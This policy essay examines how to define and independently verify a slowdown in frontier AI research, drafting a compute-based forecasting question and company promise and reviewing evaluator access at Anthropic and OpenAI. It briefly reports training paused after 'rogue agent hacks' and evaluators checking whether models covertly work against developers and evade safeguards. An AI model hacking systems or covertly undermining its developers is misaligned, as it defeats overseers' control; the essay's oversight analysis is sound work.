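Announcements can be misleading evidence of a slowdown. In August 2026 they suggested that OpenAI had slowed down and Anthropic had not, although both paused some work. On 14 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if its safeguards were followed. Four days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents. That pause was probably already under way on 14 August, and it lasted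 longer than OpenAI's two-week pause.

### One company's year under every limit

Even with full access to a company's records, whether it has slowed down depends on the definition of a slowdown. Suppose a company's total compute grows from 100 units to 300 in a year, and it cuts the share that goes to capabilities activities from 60% to 30%. Its largest training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the year before. Its best pretraining loss falls by 0.05, from 0.78 to 0.73, after falling by 0.08 the previous year. Its best model gains 18 points on a capability index, compared with 16 the year before. Agents now complete 60% of the research tasks that staff give them, up from 30%, and the agents switch to each new model on the day its training ends. The company releases no new models.

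| Standard | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of compute for capabilities activities | 60% to 30% | Slower |
| Amount of compute for capabilities activities | 60 units to 90 | Faster |
| Cap on training runs at last year's largest | Same size | Within the limit |
| Yearly fall in pretraining loss | 0.08 to 0.05 | Slower |
| Fixed limit on loss at 0.75 | Reached 0.73 | Over the limit |
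| Yearly rise in capability score | 16 points to 18 | Faster |
| AI's part in the research | Tasks completed doubled | Faster |
| 60-day wait before new models do research | No wait | Over the limit |
| Public releases | None | Stopped |
| Date of dangerous capabilities, compared with what would have happened | Unknown | Unknown |

The results in the first two rows differ because total compute tripled. The results in the two rows on loss differ because one measures how fast loss changes and the other measures its level. A company that has slowed down can still cross a threshold.

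Loss and the capability score diverge for a different reason. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, 50% more research compute makes research about 22% faster, before counting the better agents. The company was therefore putting more effort into research but improving its loss more slowly. Pretraining may have become harder to improve, or the company may have moved chips to reinforcement learning, which would raise the capability score without lowering the loss. An auditor would need the training records to tell which.

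The chief executive could truthfully tell shareholders that the company had halved its research share, stopped building larger models, improved its loss more slowly and released nothing. A critic could also truthfully say that the company was doing more research than ever, with more automation, and that its models were improving faster. The critic has the better case, because the company made up elsewhere for whatever it held back. For example, a training run of the same size would produce a better model each year as methods improved. But neither can fill in the last row, because neither knows how much the company would have gained without any restraint, which might have been 30 points.

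Without the company's help, an outsider could check only the table's row on releases, which is the least informative about the pace of research.

### A question that an outsider could settle

The following question tries to avoid these problems:

> In 2027, will at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI each announce a cut in the computing power they use for capabilities activities, and then stay at least 25% below their daily average for October to December 2026 for 90 days in a row? Computing power is measured in chip-hours, converted to Nvidia H100s, and includes work other firms do for the company. Capabilities activities are all research and development except safety research without significant effects on capabilities. They also include serving customers when the company later trains on the output. Misuse classifiers are exempt. The answer is yes if, by 31 March 2028,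 an independent evaluator with access to each company's computing logs has published a statement that the company met these conditions, and no otherwise.

The scope is a list of named companies because definitions of a leading company go out of date or include too many companies. The Metaculus list of 2023 included Microsoft but not xAI, which had yet to release a model. *AI safety forecasting questions* counts any laboratory that has, in the past two years, done a run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever. That definition stays current, but it would let two much smaller companies settle a question about the frontier. Requiring two companies prevents one company's own problems from deciding the answer.

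The baseline is a past period because plans are easy to inflate and nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. The question measures an amount of research compute rather than a share, so growth in a company's total compute can't hide an increase in research compute. Companies would have to label their old computing jobs, and some labels would be wrong, which is one reason the threshold is 25%. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute reports that research fell from 66 units to 49.5, but labelling errors made the first figure 6 units too high and the second 6 units too low. The true fall would be small, from 60 units to 55.5. With the same errors, a 10% threshold would have let the company pass without cutting anything.

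Ninety days is long enough to exclude a brief pause after an accident or a gap between two large training runs. Final training runs account for a minority of research spending, so to pass the test a company would also have to reduce its experiments.

The exemptions follow Dean and Larsen's categories. The question leaves out the company's motives for the cut because an outsider can't observe them. It requires an announcement because otherwise a fire at a data centre might count as a slowdown.

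If a forecasting question resolves as "no" whenever nobody confirms a slowdown, a forecast of 3% could mean that companies are unlikely to slow down, or that they are unlikely to let anyone confirm it. A forecasting site could distinguish the two by also asking whether any evaluator will publish a statement on a company's research compute, whatever the evaluator finds.

### A promise that an outsider could settle

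A company's promise can be stricter, because the company controls its own records and can open them:

> From 1 February to 31 July 2027, we will use at least 25% less computing power for capabilities activities each month than we averaged per month from October to December 2026. Until 60 days after the last change to a model's weights, our staff may study that model but may not use it to do research. An independent evaluator will report every month whether we kept this promise, broke it, or did not let the evaluator check. We will treat the last as a breach. We may withdraw with 30 days' public notice.

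The promise uses the same definitions as the forecasting question. It covers one company, which could make the promise without waiting for the government, as David Sacks demanded in September. Six months is long enough to affect more than one experiment or training run, and short enough that the company could plausibly agree to it without knowing what its rivals will do.

The waiting period exists because a company with fewer chips but much better agents might do as much research as before. The rule has no exemption for safety research, so the evaluator only has to check the model's age, not the purpose of the work. Safety teams can still study the new model with help from an older one.

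The 25% cut is harsher than it sounds. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year and research took 66% of it in late 2026, the research share would have to fall to about 37% by the start of February and below 20% by the end of July. Without the promise, the company would by then have had about 2.7 times as much research compute as in late 2026. The company might refuse such a deal. A promise to hold research compute steady would be easier to accept, but harder to distinguish from an error in the accounts.

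A company that believes a rival is about to overtake it will probably stop complying whatever it has signed. The withdrawal clause at least requires 30 days' notice, which gives other companies and the government time to react.

The promise doesn't cover more efficient kernels, which would let the company do more with each chip-hour, or ideas the company could store up until August. Keeping the promise would show that the company had restricted two important inputs to research, but not by how many months it had delayed dangerous capabilities.

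### The test of autumn 2026

We can test the question on recent events by moving its dates back, so that the baseline is April to June 2026 and the 90 days fall between 1 September and 5 December. The endorsements of 12 September wouldn't count, since nobody announced a cut in compute, and the agreements with evaluators wouldn't count either. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September, but it gave no figure for research compute, and no evaluator has published one.

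Anthropic's measures of 30 November would fail too. Delaying one pretraining run does not cut research, because the chips can run experiments in the meantime. The pause in releases does not affect research. The 14-day wait does limit research, but by restricting which models do the work rather than how much compute they use. Failing seems like the right result for the delayed run, since the delay's effect is two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model.

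Anthropic's transfer of more than a hundred people, including senior leads, out of capabilities work could slow research without changing the number of chip-hours, so a question about chip-hours would miss that slowdown. Counting staff as well would catch it, but the company could then dispute how each job is classified, and agents are taking over much of the work anyway.

No company made a promise like the draft in this period. Anthropic came closest with its pretraining delay, which names a particular activity and has a minimum length. But outsiders can't check the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when to end the delay. Its 14-day wait is shorter than the draft's 60 days and exempts safety research.

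OpenAI's Preparedness Framework pledged to halt development of any model that reached the "critical" level until safeguards were ready. In August the company could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused some work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold and set out stronger safeguards. This looks roughly like the procedure OpenAI had promised. But the company itself decided when the model had crossed the threshold, which work to pause and when the safeguards were good enough. According to Axios, it was also rewriting the framework at the time. Outsiders can tell that OpenAI responded to the danger, but not whether it kept its promise.

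Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing differently. In a post on X reported by Axios, she argued that it means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. On Toner's definition, an evaluator would need to judge the safeguards instead of counting chip-hours.

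### Who could judge?

The draft question and promise both need an evaluator who can see a company's computing logs and is free to publish a verdict. Amodei's September essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), calls evaluators with employee-like access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Since then, two companies have given evaluators access, on quite different terms.

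Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

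These terms could support a verdict on whether the drafted promise was kept, particularly because Anthropic plans to let evaluators monitor how it allocates compute. But Anthropic lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, which is why the promise calls for a verdict rather than a compute figure. A rival would learn very little about how many chips Anthropic has from the statement "The company stayed 25% below its baseline."

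Gyges doesn't think METR can be a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time. The draft promise partly deals with the risk of revocation, because locking the evaluator out would be a public breach, but it doesn't address the social ties. A second evaluator working from the same logs would help. This kind of check suits a count of chip-hours better than a judgement about whether a model is trustworthy, since two competent people should get nearly the same count.

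OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September it published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but a late verdict on a six-month promise may be useless. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

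| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Relevant limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitors | One selected run in the first phase |
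| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

None of the four has the job of adding up OpenAI's research compute, so none could say whether OpenAI had kept the drafted promise. METR might learn how large one training run was, but a cut to research would mostly affect experiments that METR has no stated access to. OpenAI would decide whether to extend the scope of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can ask for more access and that Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

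Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. Other safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The rules on evidence would also affect checks on a compute limit. Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team has moved its experiments to a partner's chips. This wouldn't appear in the logs, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. That would be better than a false assurance, but readers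 still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) already recommends that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims by developers, and this work could fit into that design. Apollo has safety claims in mind, but "we used 25% less compute for capabilities research" is easier to test than most of those. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment. Compute allocation isn't among these, so a company that followed GovAI's advice would still have to add it before anyone could verify a slowdown of the kind drafted here.

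Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would cause the most trouble for the invented company, whose new models were all internal-only because it released nothing all year. An evaluator under that restriction could have seen the capability score rise by 18 points and the agents take over more of the research. The evaluator could have given the full findings to the board's safety committee, but the public would have heard only about last year's models.
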